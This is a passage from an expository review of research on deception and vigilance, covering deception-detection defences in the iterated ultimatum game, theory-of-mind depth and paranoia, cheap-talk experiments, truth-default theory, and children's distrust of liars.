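Minimax makes less sense in a mixed-motive game such as the ultimatum game, where both players can gain from an agreement. There, the receiver uses a "grim trigger", refusing every remaining offer. The refusal costs both players money, but it is meant to make deception unprofitable, so that a sender that foresees it will behave better from the start.

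### How well the defence works

The level 1 sender in these simulations can predict when it would fail the tests, so while still posing as a random sender, it varies its offers to avoid looking too repetitive and makes some higher ones to keep the receiver's total up. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues see the sender's adaptation as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim to satisfy it.

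However, adapting in this way reduces the deceiver's gains. If the receiver accepts every offer, a random sender gives it 6 units on average over 12 rounds. To pass the reward test to the end with ω at 0.1, a deceiver has to give it about 4.6. A deceiver that imitated a random sender perfectly would gain nothing by it, because the receiver would already be responding optimally to its behaviour. The tests can therefore limit what a deceiver takes even when they don't detect it.

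The researchers then tested all 25 combinations of five δ values and five ω values, each with 50 random seeds, although a figure caption mentions 20 simulations. Their baseline was the "sucker payoff" of 0.1 per round for a deceived receiver. Against the deceiver with the lower minimum share, most combinations beat this baseline, and the best doubled it to 0.2. Against the deceiver with the higher minimum share, the receiver beat it only when δ and ω were both 0.1. Otherwise the deceiver soon triggered the permanent refusal, which narrowed the gap between the players by greatly reducing the deceiver's earnings, but left the receiver with less than 0.1 per round.

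The defence also harms receivers that face a truly random sender. Such a receiver earns about 0.5 per round without the tests and about 0.4 with the most lenient settings. With strict settings, the game often ends early and the receiver earns much less. The probability of a false alarm is below one half with the most lenient settings but almost 1 with the strictest.

These failures follow from how the tests work. With ω at 0.1, a random sender's total falls outside the permitted range in about a fifth of rounds, and with ω at 0.3, in about 60%. The receiver repeats the test every round and never reverses a failure, so the chance that a random sender will have failed grows over time.

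Suppose one setting could achieve both the best result against the less demanding deceiver and the smallest loss against a random sender. The receiver would gain 0.1 per round against the deceiver and lose 0.1 against the random sender, so it would gain overall only if it met deceivers more often than random senders. The benefit of caution therefore depends on how common deceivers are.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a similar experience in a competition where agents negotiate and try to persuade one another. Strategies that were optimal under their designers' assumptions often lost to opponents the designers had not anticipated. One conservative strategy seemed only to hurt performance in synthetic tests, but it protected the agent from deceptive opponents in the competition.

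### Gathering better evidence

A receiver can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) develops tests that keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. The method works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets each round against the assumption that the players are behaving as expected. If the assumption is true, the monitor cannot expect to make money, and the chance that its money ever grows to 20 units is at most 5%.

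A receiver in the ultimatum game could place a bet of this kind by multiplying its stake each round by 1.5 minus the offer. An offer of 0.1 would multiply the stake by 1.4, and an offer of 0.9 by 0.6. Against a random sender, the multiplier averages 1. If a sender opened with 0.5 and then always offered 0.1, the stake would pass 20 in the tenth round. The reward test described earlier would have excluded the random type in the third round. The bet therefore has a lower risk of a false alarm, but the receiver would face seven more rounds of poor offers before excluding the random type.

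Gauthier and colleagues prove their results for repeated games in which players draw their actions independently from a fixed strategy. A deceiver that builds up a false impression and then changes its behaviour doesn't fit that assumption.

Watching the sender may not be enough either. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested a model of another agent by comparing its actions with sequences sampled from the model, much as ℵ-IPOMDP does. In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, between agents that did not react to each other, the better versions of their test were nearly always right. When the agents adapted to each other, the test still handled correct models well but gave mixed results for incorrect ones. A wrong model can look right if the situations in which it fails never arise. The test became more accurate when the agent running it chose its own actions at random, which exposed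 more of the other agent's behaviour.

The receiver in the ultimatum game has the same difficulty. Once it believes that the sender is random, it accepts everything and so learns little about how the sender reacts to a refusal. Refusing occasionally would test this belief while giving up little, since a threshold sender, unlike a random one, raises its offer in response. A level 1 sender that expected the test could also ignore the refusal, but it would then give up some chances to respond profitably. Alon and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

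### Whether the sender believes the threat

Permanent refusal deters only a sender that knows about it and believes the receiver will carry it out. The level 1 sender in the simulations knows about it because it can simulate the receiver's whole decision procedure. A sender without that knowledge might discover the policy only by triggering it, and by then both sides have already lost.

A sender may also doubt the threat. Once the alarm has gone off, refusing an offer of 0.1 costs the receiver 0.1. In the last round, there are no later offers for a refusal to improve, so a receiver that cares only about money would accept. The threat weakens towards the end of the game, as the value of a good reputation does.

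People sometimes punish a partner at their own expense. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) analysed a ten-round trust game played by 93 pairs. In each round, an investor received 20 units and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one pair, the trustee returned little in the third round, and the investor sent nothing in the fourth. The same thing happened in the sixth and seventh rounds. An earlier I-POMDP model predicted these drops to zero in only 11% and 13.5% of simulated runs.

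Hula and colleagues explained such behaviour better by adding irritation to the model. A player who receives less than expected may become irritated, stop cooperating and reason less deeply about the partner. This work, which Alon and colleagues built on, suggests that people can respond to disappointment without first working out their partner's plan, although an irritated investor need not think anyone has deceived them.

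Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, worked out when such a threat can hold up among self-interested players. Their players agree on how often each will take each action, test whether the others are keeping to the agreement, and punish permanently if a test fails. The game never ends, and the punishment is itself an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to stop. Cooperation then holds, at least approximately, if the players are patient enough:

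β^τ ≥ [best payoff − (1 − γ) × agreed payoff] ÷ [best payoff − punishment payoff]

Here β is how much a player values each round relative to the one before, τ is the longest expected time to detect a significant deviation, and γ is the upper limit on the probability of false punishment. Suppose the best payoff is 1, the agreed payoff is 0.6, the punishment payoff is 0.2 and γ is 5%. If detection takes 10 rounds, players must value each round at least 94% as much as the one before. If it takes 100 rounds, they must value it at least 99.4% as much. A slower, more careful test therefore deters only more patient players.

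Capitaine and colleagues could not combine every desirable property in one test. One version limits the probability of false punishment over the whole game but covers only deviations that stay the same from round to round. Another tests separate blocks of rounds and covers any deviation, including a deceiver's change of strategy during the game, but gives no overall limit on false punishment. Under the second version, players also still have an incentive to carry out the threat after nearly any course of play.

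### When the model is simply wrong

An alarm shows only that the receiver's models do not fit. In the simulations, Alon and colleagues assume that the only cause of a poor fit is a sender at an unmodelled level, but they acknowledge other causes. The receiver may have started with mistaken beliefs about what senders want, or the sender may make more random errors than expected. A sender can also trigger the alarm by being too generous, because the reward test rejects totals that are too high as well as too low. The receiver could drop the upper limit, but it would then miss a deceiver that is generous to gain its trust.

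A sender simpler than the receiver expects can also set off the alarm, because a level k receiver in this framework considers only senders at level k − 1. Including all the lower levels would remove that problem. The other causes are harder to fix, because the receiver runs its tests with the same models it uses to interpret the sender. If those models are poor, permanent refusal will punish senders that have done nothing wrong. Alon and colleagues suggest that such an overactive alarm could help explain paranoid thinking. They propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each model fits, which would allow a milder response to a slight mismatch.

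An agent can also limit the damage that a wrong model does. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent for two-player zero-sum games that starts with an equilibrium strategy, which is safe but makes little use of an opponent's mistakes. As the agent learns the opponent's habits, it looks for more profitable strategies. Before adopting one, it calculates how much the strategy would lose on average against the worst possible opponent, and rejects it if the loss exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model can still reduce the agent's winnings, but the agent's expected loss stays within the limit.

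Li and Huang compared this agent with one that waited for strong evidence before switching strategy completely. Against 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, their agent gained 6.2 times as much as the other once play had settled. It never broke its safety limit in tests of 36,000 hands across three games. The method requires a game small enough for the agent to calculate the worst case exactly, which is rarely possible with ordinary reports. A listener can still apply the principle roughly, by risking no more on a report than it could tolerate losing if it were wrong about the sender.

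Such a limit also reduces the harm from a patient deceiver's final betrayal, which an agent cannot predict by testing past behaviour. Alon and colleagues compare this kind of deceiver to the witch in Hansel and Gretel, who feeds the children well before she tries to eat them.

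## Does deeper reasoning protect the listener or make it wrongly suspicious?

A listener that reasons more deeply can see through more elaborate tricks, but it may also suspect a trick where there is none. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* examines both effects in simulations of the iterated ultimatum game.

The researchers ran every pairing of sender and receiver for 12 rounds with 20 random seeds. The receivers reason at level 0 or level 2 and face the same random senders, threshold senders and level 1 deceivers as in the ℵ-IPOMDP simulations. Some receivers gain from any offer, while others gain only from offers above 0.35.

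### Gains against deceivers and losses against simpler senders

The level 0 receiver mistakes the deceiver for a random sender. The level 2 receiver recognizes the deception because it can simulate a level 1 sender's plans, and it bluffs in return. It refuses low offers, even if it would gain from any offer, so that the deceiver takes it for a demanding level 0 receiver. A deceiver with the higher minimum share then improves its offers. The sender keeps an advantage, since it never has to offer more than 0.4, but the receiver narrows the gap. Deeper reasoning therefore helps the receiver partly by letting it deceive the deceiver, as well as discount its reports.

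The level 2 receiver needs about five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while the level 0 receiver needs two. This mild false suspicion is hard to avoid. A level 0 receiver knows of no reason why anyone would imitate a random sender, but a receiver that allows for imitators needs more evidence to rule them out. Similarly, the careful listener in the box example gave an honest sender less credit than the trusting listener did.

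The more serious loss comes against threshold senders. A level 0 receiver usually recognises a threshold sender from its first offer. If the receiver would gain from any offer, it keeps refusing until the offers reach about 0.5. The level 2 receiver expects a strategic sender to be a level 1 deceiver, which would start with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, but a threshold sender starts at zero.

Suppose the receiver initially considers a random sender and two kinds of deceiver equally likely, and expects either kind of deceiver to open with zero only once in 1,000 games. A random sender does so once in 11 games. After an opening offer of zero, the receiver is therefore 98% sure that the sender is random. It then accepts most of the low offers, so the threshold sender seldom has to improve them.

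### How the receiver's policy protects its mistake

The level 2 receiver's false belief persists because it leads the receiver to act in a way that keeps contrary evidence from appearing. Random senders and threshold senders react differently to a refusal, but the receiver rarely refuses, so it rarely sees the difference. Similarly, a shopper who believes that a shop's prices are fixed never haggles, and so never learns that the shopkeeper would have accepted less.

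However, the receiver here believes the sender has no plan, which is different from suspecting it. The receiver then gives up trying to influence the sender, which the researchers describe as a form of helplessness. Their claim that overly cautious agents suspect guileless partners fits the slow recognition of random senders better than the more harmful failure with threshold senders. The simulations give good evidence that reasoning too deeply can hurt the listener, but weaker evidence that it makes the listener suspicious.

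The researchers also made the agents' behaviour noisier. In the main simulations, if one offer would earn a threshold sender 0.1 more than another, the sender was about 22,000 times as likely to choose it. In the noisier version, it was only 1.1 times as likely. The level 0 receiver could then barely tell the senders apart. The level 2 receiver still misidentified random senders, taking them for level 1 senders with the lower minimum share that were making mistakes, but it no longer saw their erratic offers as a deliberate trick. The researchers conclude that erratic behaviour leads to suspicion only when the receiver thinks it is intentional.

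### One level below, or a mixture of levels

The level 2 receiver's worst mistake depends on the researchers' built-in assumption that a strategic sender always reasons exactly one level below the receiver. The receiver does model threshold senders, because it simulates a level 1 sender that simulates a level 0 receiver thinking about threshold senders. But it never considers that the real sender might be a threshold sender.

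The researchers acknowledge this limitation. One remedy they suggest comes from Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, whose players expect to meet opponents at every lower level. Camerer and colleagues count steps of thinking, starting from 0 for a player who chooses at random, so the level 2 receiver would be a three-step thinker. They assume that the share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, where τ is the average number of steps:

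f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k ÷ k!

An average of 1.5 steps fits the results of many games. In the model, a k-step thinker knows how common the lower types are relative to one another, but overlooks everyone who thinks at least as deeply as it does:

belief that an opponent takes h steps = f(h) ÷ [f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(k − 1)]

The table compares the two assumptions for a three-step thinker when the average is 1.5.

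| Opponent's steps | Actual share | Belief if everyone is one step below | Belief spread over lower steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 31% |
| 3 or more | 19% | 0% | 0% |

Under the stricter assumption, that everyone else reasons exactly one step less, deeper thinkers have less accurate beliefs about others. A five-step thinker would expect everyone else to take four steps, although only about 5% of people do. Camerer and colleagues call these "increasingly irrational expectations". If players instead expect a mix of people who take fewer steps than they do, deeper thinkers have more accurate beliefs, and eventually an extra step makes no difference to what they do.

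This change would probably prevent the level 2 receiver's worst mistake. The senders in the ultimatum game take either zero steps or two. With the shares in the table, the receiver would initially assign a 47% probability to the simplest senders and 53% to level 1 deceivers. If it divided the 47% equally among random senders and the two kinds of threshold sender, an opening offer of zero would make it about 95% sure that it faced a threshold sender. It would then know to refuse low offers.

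Mixed beliefs would not remove the delay in recognising random senders, because the level 2 receiver already considers both random senders and deceivers that imitate them. Mixed beliefs would also require more computation, and the receiver would still have no model of a sender at its own level or above.

People often seem to hold mixed beliefs of this kind. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked participants to predict how other people had played a set of games. Participants often expected a few players to follow a naive strategy and others to choose the best response to it.

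### What each added level is worth

If a deep reasoner can also reason at lower levels, extra depth should do less harm. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tests agents with this ability in four competitive games. Three are versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses one per round. The higher token wins the round.

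Each agent makes a separate prediction at each level above 0 that it can use, and keeps a confidence score for that level. The scores start at zero, so at first it relies only on the opponent's past moves. After each move, it updates the score for a level as follows, where λ is its learning speed:

- If the prediction was wrong, the new score is (1 − λ) × the old score.
- If the prediction was right and no lower level made the same prediction, the new score is λ + (1 − λ) × the old score.
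- If a lower level above 0 also made the right prediction, the score stays the same.

In one example, λ is 0.6 and the agent's level 1 and level 2 predictions are both right. Its confidence in level 1 rises from 0.90 to 0.96, while its confidence in level 2 stays at 0.10. The agent adopts a more elaborate explanation only if that explanation predicts something a simpler one doesn't, which makes the agent less likely to overestimate an opponent.

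Agents reasoning at levels 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents one level below them. Level 3 gave only a small further advantage, and level 4 helped only in special circumstances. In Limited Bidding, where scores run from −1 to 1, a level 3 agent's average score against a level 2 opponent exceeded 0.1 only when the opponent did not learn. A version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves produced a similar pattern, so a shortage of possible moves does not explain the small gains at higher levels.

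de Weerd and colleagues trace the small benefit of level 3 to the way a level 2 opponent reacts when its predictions fail. It loses confidence in them and goes back to simpler play, then becomes more confident again when the level 3 agent tries to exploit this. The constant switching makes it hard to predict. A listener may therefore get some protection just from abandoning a failed model.

In de Weerd and colleagues' games, agents did about as well against opponents more than one level below them as against opponents one level below. The level 2 receiver in the ultimatum game did much worse against a simple sender, but it could not switch to a simpler explanation, and its own choices kept it from seeing the evidence. In de Weerd and colleagues' games, both players' moves always become visible.

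De Weerd and colleagues also found that in simple games, remembering more of an opponent's past behaviour helped more than modelling its mind. This gives some support to judging senders by their record in simple situations. In the game Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory alone did not provide.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that deeper reasoning can reduce an agent's gains even when the agent infers its opponent's level. In a competitive game of hide-and-seek, their agents always gained against less sophisticated opponents, but gained less as the difference in levels increased. When two equally sophisticated agents competed, each usually concluded that the other was one level below it, the highest level it could represent. Competition can therefore lead an agent to attribute to its opponent the deepest reasoning it can represent,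 even if it starts without assuming a particular level.

In a game that rewarded coordination, Devaine and colleagues found no advantage in reasoning beyond level 2, and less sophisticated agents benefited from a more sophisticated partner. *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), reports that reasoning at levels 1 and 2 can help a sender and a receiver establish communication faster, but that agents sometimes cooperate better at lower levels.

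Language-model agents can have similar trouble. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), two level 1 agents failed to coordinate because, after each failure, each predicted that the other would change its choice. Deeper reasoning that helps against a deceiver can therefore hinder coordination with an agent that isn't trying to deceive.

### Paranoia and the intentions of others

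Paranoia involves unfounded beliefs that other people intend harm, so studying it is one way to look for false suspicion in people. Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, gave 3,229 people a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts. The participants were then recipients or observers in a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, alone decides how much money to give the other. They rated how far self-interest and a wish to cause harm had motivated the dictator.

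Participants generally saw more harmful intent in unfair dictators than in fair ones, and more paranoid participants saw more of it in both. This fits a change in bias, meaning a greater readiness to see harm in any behaviour. It does not require deeper reasoning, because someone can believe that a dictator is spiteful without wondering what the dictator thinks they believe.

In *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* (2017), Raihani and Bell examined the behaviour as well as the beliefs of 2,132 people. They reasoned that distrust would lead paranoid people to make higher offers in an ultimatum game, where the partner can refuse, but not in a dictator game, where the partner must accept. Highly paranoid participants made lower offers in both games, and paranoia also predicted more punishment. Raihani and Bell concluded that distrust might not be the best explanation for reduced cooperation,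 and suggested greater self-interest as an alternative.

The punishment fits poorly with the simulations' account of paranoia. The level 2 receiver loses money to threshold senders because it accepts poor offers too readily. A person who punished a threshold sender by refusing poor offers would get better ones. But Raihani and Bell measured punishment in a dictator game, so their results don't show how paranoid people would respond to a long series of low offers.

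Studies of learning have had mixed results. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* (Barnby, Bell and colleagues, 2020) linked existing paranoid beliefs to less learning about other people and more uncertainty about harmful intent. But in an earlier experiment by Barnby and colleagues, people high in paranoia began with high ratings of harmful intent and lowered them when a partner was consistently fair, so their suspicion could be corrected. Recipients in a dictator game see how the partner divides the money whatever they do, so these experiments can't show whether people's own choices would hide the evidence against a false belief.

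### Testing people against partners of known level

The ultimatum-game researchers proposed a more direct test. Participants would play several games of at least 12 rounds against computer senders at levels from −1 to 2. The researchers expect most people to adjust to each partner. They predict that people high in paranoia will reason too deeply about simple partners but do as well as anyone else against level 1 deceivers. They expect patients with persecutory delusions to make the same mistakes more often and to take longer to correct them.

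No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest, *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), studied 553 people playing versions of rock-paper-scissors. Some participants faced computer opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. In a separate check, participants could not tell such opponents from human ones.

About 78% of those who faced the computer opponents inferred the correct levels. On average, participants scored above chance against opponents at every level, but they scored lower against deeper ones. Buergi and colleagues also found that people's choices fitted a model in which players spread their beliefs over several levels. Most healthy adults therefore do not seem to share the level 2 receiver's rigid assumption. But the players saw each other's choice after every round, so they could not make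 that receiver's self-sealing mistake. The published results also cover only healthy participants, so they do not show whether paranoid people adjust as well.

*Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* used similar methods with 24 autistic adults and 24 other adults, who played hide-and-seek against computer opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2, and against one that followed a partly random sequence.

An experiment on paranoia would need threshold senders and a way to show participants how those senders react to refusals. For example, the computer could occasionally change a participant's acceptance to a refusal, with the participant's knowledge. If people with higher paranoia accepted more low offers from threshold senders, but began refusing them after seeing that a refusal brought a better offer, that would support the idea that accepting low offers had kept them from testing a false belief.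 If they refused low offers from the start and still saw harmful intent when the offers improved, a general expectation of harm would be a better explanation.

Researchers could rerun the simulations with a level 2 receiver that considers senders at every lower level. If this receiver did as well as the level 0 receiver against threshold senders and kept its advantage against deceivers, the earlier losses would have come from the assumption about the sender's level rather than from deeper reasoning itself.

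## Do people learn to discount interested or lying sources?

Most adults can work out how deeply an opponent reasons if they see its move after every round of a game. A customer listening to a sales pitch has less evidence to learn from, and may not find out for years whether the pitch was true. The salesman loses nothing by making a claim and earns more if the customer believes it. Economists have worked out how a fully rational listener should treat such reports, and experimenters have compared real listeners with that standard.

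### What a rational listener should believe

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of costless messages, or "cheap talk". The sender knows something the listener needs to know, but the two want the listener to act on it somewhat differently. Suppose a department needs between 0 and 100 in funding, with every amount equally likely, and only its head knows how much. The finance director wants to grant exactly that amount, while the head wants 10 more.

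The head can't credibly name an exact figure. If the director believed exact figures, the head would add 10 to each one. The director would then start subtracting 10, and the head would add more. A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the head says "low" if the department needs less than 30 and "high" otherwise, and the director grants the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. If the department needs exactly 30, the head wants 40, which is equally far from both grants. The head prefers 15 when the department needs less than 30 and 65 when it needs more, so the head gains nothing by lying.

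The head can convey less as the two sides' interests diverge. A head who wants 5 more than the department needs can use up to three different reports, and one who wants 10 more can use up to two. One who wants 25 more can convey nothing, so the director should ignore whatever the head says. The model also has equilibria in which the head conveys less, so experimenters usually compare people's behavior with the most informative equilibrium.

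Listeners should be even harsher when a sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose inspectors grade restaurants from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and restaurants may choose whether to display their grades. If customers assumed that a restaurant with no grade on display was average, restaurants with a 4 or 5 would display theirs. The rest would then average 2, so those with a 3 would gain by displaying theirs too. That would lower the average of the remaining restaurants to 1.5, so those with a 2 would do the same. Only restaurants with a 1 gain nothing by displaying their grades, so customers should assume that a restaurant with no grade on display has a 1.

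### How people treat messages and silence

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. As the model predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the listeners'. Average earnings were also very close to the prediction. But senders revealed more of the truth, and listeners relied more on what they heard, than in the model's most informative equilibrium.

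The listeners' extra trust may have been reasonable, since the senders were more truthful than the theory predicts. However, a listener who made the best use of such informative messages should have earned more than predicted, and on average the listeners did not.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same excess of truth among Taiwanese participants in a related game with five possible states. The same participants came closer to equilibrium in a version with three states. Some of the excess may therefore arise because the reasoning is difficult, although a dislike of lying could also contribute.

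*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders, each with private interests, sent messages to one listener at the same time. Both exaggerated despite competing with each other, though they still conveyed more than the theory predicts. The exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down.

People are also often not skeptical enough when a source withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Listeners acted on their beliefs about the withheld information, but many judged it too leniently unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted listeners' actions accurately. How much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions, so listeners' leniency gave senders a reason to withhold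 bad news.

### Trusting a sender with a good record

During the Second World War, Germany took over a Soviet spy network known as the Red Orchestra and kept transmitting to Moscow in its name. At first the Germans sent some accurate and important information, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until they needed to deceive it. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, used this story to introduce a laboratory game based on Sobel's credibility model.

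The experiment took place in Paris with 417 people, mostly students. A sender and a listener played 20 periods. In each period, the sender saw a hidden number, either 0 or 1, and reported 0 or 1 to the listener. The listener then picked any number from 0 to 1, earning more the closer it was to the hidden number, while a human sender earned more the farther away it was. The listener learned the hidden number at the end of each period. Period 5 counted five times as much as any other.

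In the standard version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The researchers told listeners this, and also that human senders lied about half the time overall, but did not tell them what human senders earned.

The payoffs make it easy to see how much a listener discounts a report. A listener who hears "1" and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is false should pick 0.7 to earn the most in that period. The distance between the report and the choice, here 0.3, is therefore the listener's estimate of the chance of a lie.

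Suppose a listener assumes that human senders are equally likely to lie in every period. With each true report, the listener becomes more confident that the sender is a computer, and the estimated chance of a lie falls from 0.40 in period 1 to 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10 in period 5. A human sender who expects this reasoning does best to tell the truth four times and then lie in period 5, when it matters most.

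About 28% of human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, twice the share in the game's equilibrium. After four true reports, a listener was slightly more likely to be facing one of these senders than a computer, so the fifth report was little more informative than a coin toss. Yet the average distance in period 5 was only about 0.29, almost the same as in period 4. Over the first five periods, these senders earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

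Among listeners who had heard four true reports, 57% never became more cautious from one period to the next, through period 5. Another 24% first became more cautious in period 5. This second group could expect to earn 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the first. Listeners did much better after they had caught a sender lying. Their average distance was then 0.475, close to the 0.5 of someone who ignores the report.

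The experiment is weaker evidence of how many people would choose to deceive in this way, because each human sender in the 20-period game had to send between 9 and 11 false reports. When Ettinger and Jehiel ended the game after period 5 and removed this quota, only 5% of senders used the tactic. Neither the standard equilibrium nor the researchers' own theory explained how people played this shorter game.

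### Seeing what a speaker stands to gain

Ettinger and Jehiel's listeners had to guess what human senders wanted. People may do better when they can see a speaker's motive. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths studied this in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). In their model, an adviser cares about a mixture of two things:

adviser's goal = w × listener's gain + (1 − w) × adviser's own gain

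Here w is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (completely selfish) to 1 (completely altruistic). The adviser chooses a recommendation using the same kind of formula as the I-POMDP senders described earlier, and the listener reasons backwards from the advice.

Suppose an adviser recommends one of two credit cards. The recommended card is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse for the listener than the other, and the adviser may receive a bonus worth one unit for recommending it. If λ is 3 and the adviser expects the listener to follow the advice, a simplified version of the model gives these probabilities that the recommended card is better:

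| Adviser's benevolence | Without a bonus | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The bonus gives the adviser another reason to recommend the card, so the recommendation becomes weaker evidence that the card is good. The effect is largest when the adviser is moderately benevolent, because a very benevolent adviser would hardly mislead the listener for the money, and a very selfish one wasn't informative even without the bonus.

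In the first experiment, 626 adults in the United States read about advice on a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card scenario, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus reduced trust less when the adviser was closer to them. In each scenario, the correlation between the model's average predictions and the average ratings across the 16 combinations was at least 0.94.

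A much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's gain from the adviser's benevolence, explained about 32% of the variation in individual ratings, about the same as the full model. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 adults, in which the adviser's gain also benefited the listener. For example, the adviser and listener split the credit card bonus. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more. The full model's predictions correlated positively with the ratings of 78% of participants, compared with only 35% for the simple rule.

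So people can do more than distrust anyone who is paid. Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that people might still use one simple rule when interests conflict and another when they coincide. In the second experiment, the researchers also gave participants a lot of help by explaining how the interests were linked, and they excluded 83 people who had not understood. Both experiments used imaginary decisions and told participants what the adviser stood to gain, so they show that people can use a motive when someone points it out, but they don't show whether people look for one themselves.

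Real competition between players also affects trust. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions online, one after the other. The second player saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer. When players had an incentive to compete, first players gave more dishonest advice and second players were less influenced by what they saw. The experiment addresses why people in many experiments make too little use of helpful information from others, which is puzzling if people are simply gullible.

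People who know that someone wants to mislead them must still work out what is true. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by providers with different intentions. They found limits to how well people reason from random or deliberately misleading clues.

### Is trust a sensible default?

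The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that trust is usually the right policy. According to his truth-default theory, people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is a lie, and become suspicious only when prompted by something such as an obvious motive or a contradiction. This works because most reports are honest. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) notes that American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day, although this figure depends on honest self-reporting. According to Mascaro and Morin, the poor lie detection described earlier extends to experts and to people who know the speaker well.

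Suppose five reports in 100 are lies. A listener who believes everything is right 95 times. A more suspicious listener watches for nervous behaviour and correctly classifies 60% of lies and 60% of true reports. This listener catches three lies but rejects 38 true reports, so is right only 60 times. Of the 41 reports this listener rejects, only three, or about 7%, are lies.

The suspicious listener's problem is low sensitivity, a poor ability to tell true reports from false ones. Shifting their bias towards belief or disbelief only trades one kind of error for the other. With these numbers, suspicion is worthwhile only if believing a lie does about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a true report.

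The calculation changes when the speaker has an apparent motive to lie. If half of the reports from people with something to gain are lies, a report from one of them that looks like a lie has a 60% chance of being one. A low overall rate of lying therefore doesn't justify trusting a salesman. In Levine's theory, such a motive is a reason for suspicion.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic vigilance* (2010) that people need more protection than a trusting default provides. They claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which keep communication worthwhile. They see other people's differing interests as a greater danger than their incompetence. Mascaro and Morin add the evolutionary argument that lies usually benefit the liar, so if listeners couldn't filter them out, people would lie more and listening would stop being worthwhile.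 On this view, lies may be rare partly because listeners are vigilant, so their rarity doesn't show that vigilance is unnecessary.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian replies in *The evolution of testimony* that speakers' honesty does more than listeners' vigilance to keep communication reliable. He draws on the same poor results in lie detection and research into animal signals. But a listener can be vigilant without reading faces, by checking a claim against other knowledge or asking who profits from it, so the lie-detection results are a weaker objection than they seem. Michaelian's emphasis on honesty does fit the behavior of Cai and Wang's senders, who told more of the truth than their interests required.

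Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment gives mixed evidence on whether people learn to discount lying sources. Listeners were wary from the first period, but the researchers had warned them about liars. Most then grew more trusting as true reports came in, and the sudden rise in stakes did not make them suspicious. They became wary immediately after a single lie.

### When children start to distrust a liar

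Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. Even three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one, but children did not understand that what a speaker described as a liar said was false until they were four. At around four, they also began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive, and they got better at this over the next two years.

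Younger children learn little from experience alone. Mascaro and Morin describe a sticker game much like the one with helpers and trickers, in which an adult always pointed to the empty one of two bowls. The experimenters told the children that the adult was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they chose wrongly. The children saw where the sticker was after each of ten trials, yet the three-year-olds did not learn to choose the other bowl. In games like this, children usually start to distrust a misleading informant at four or five.

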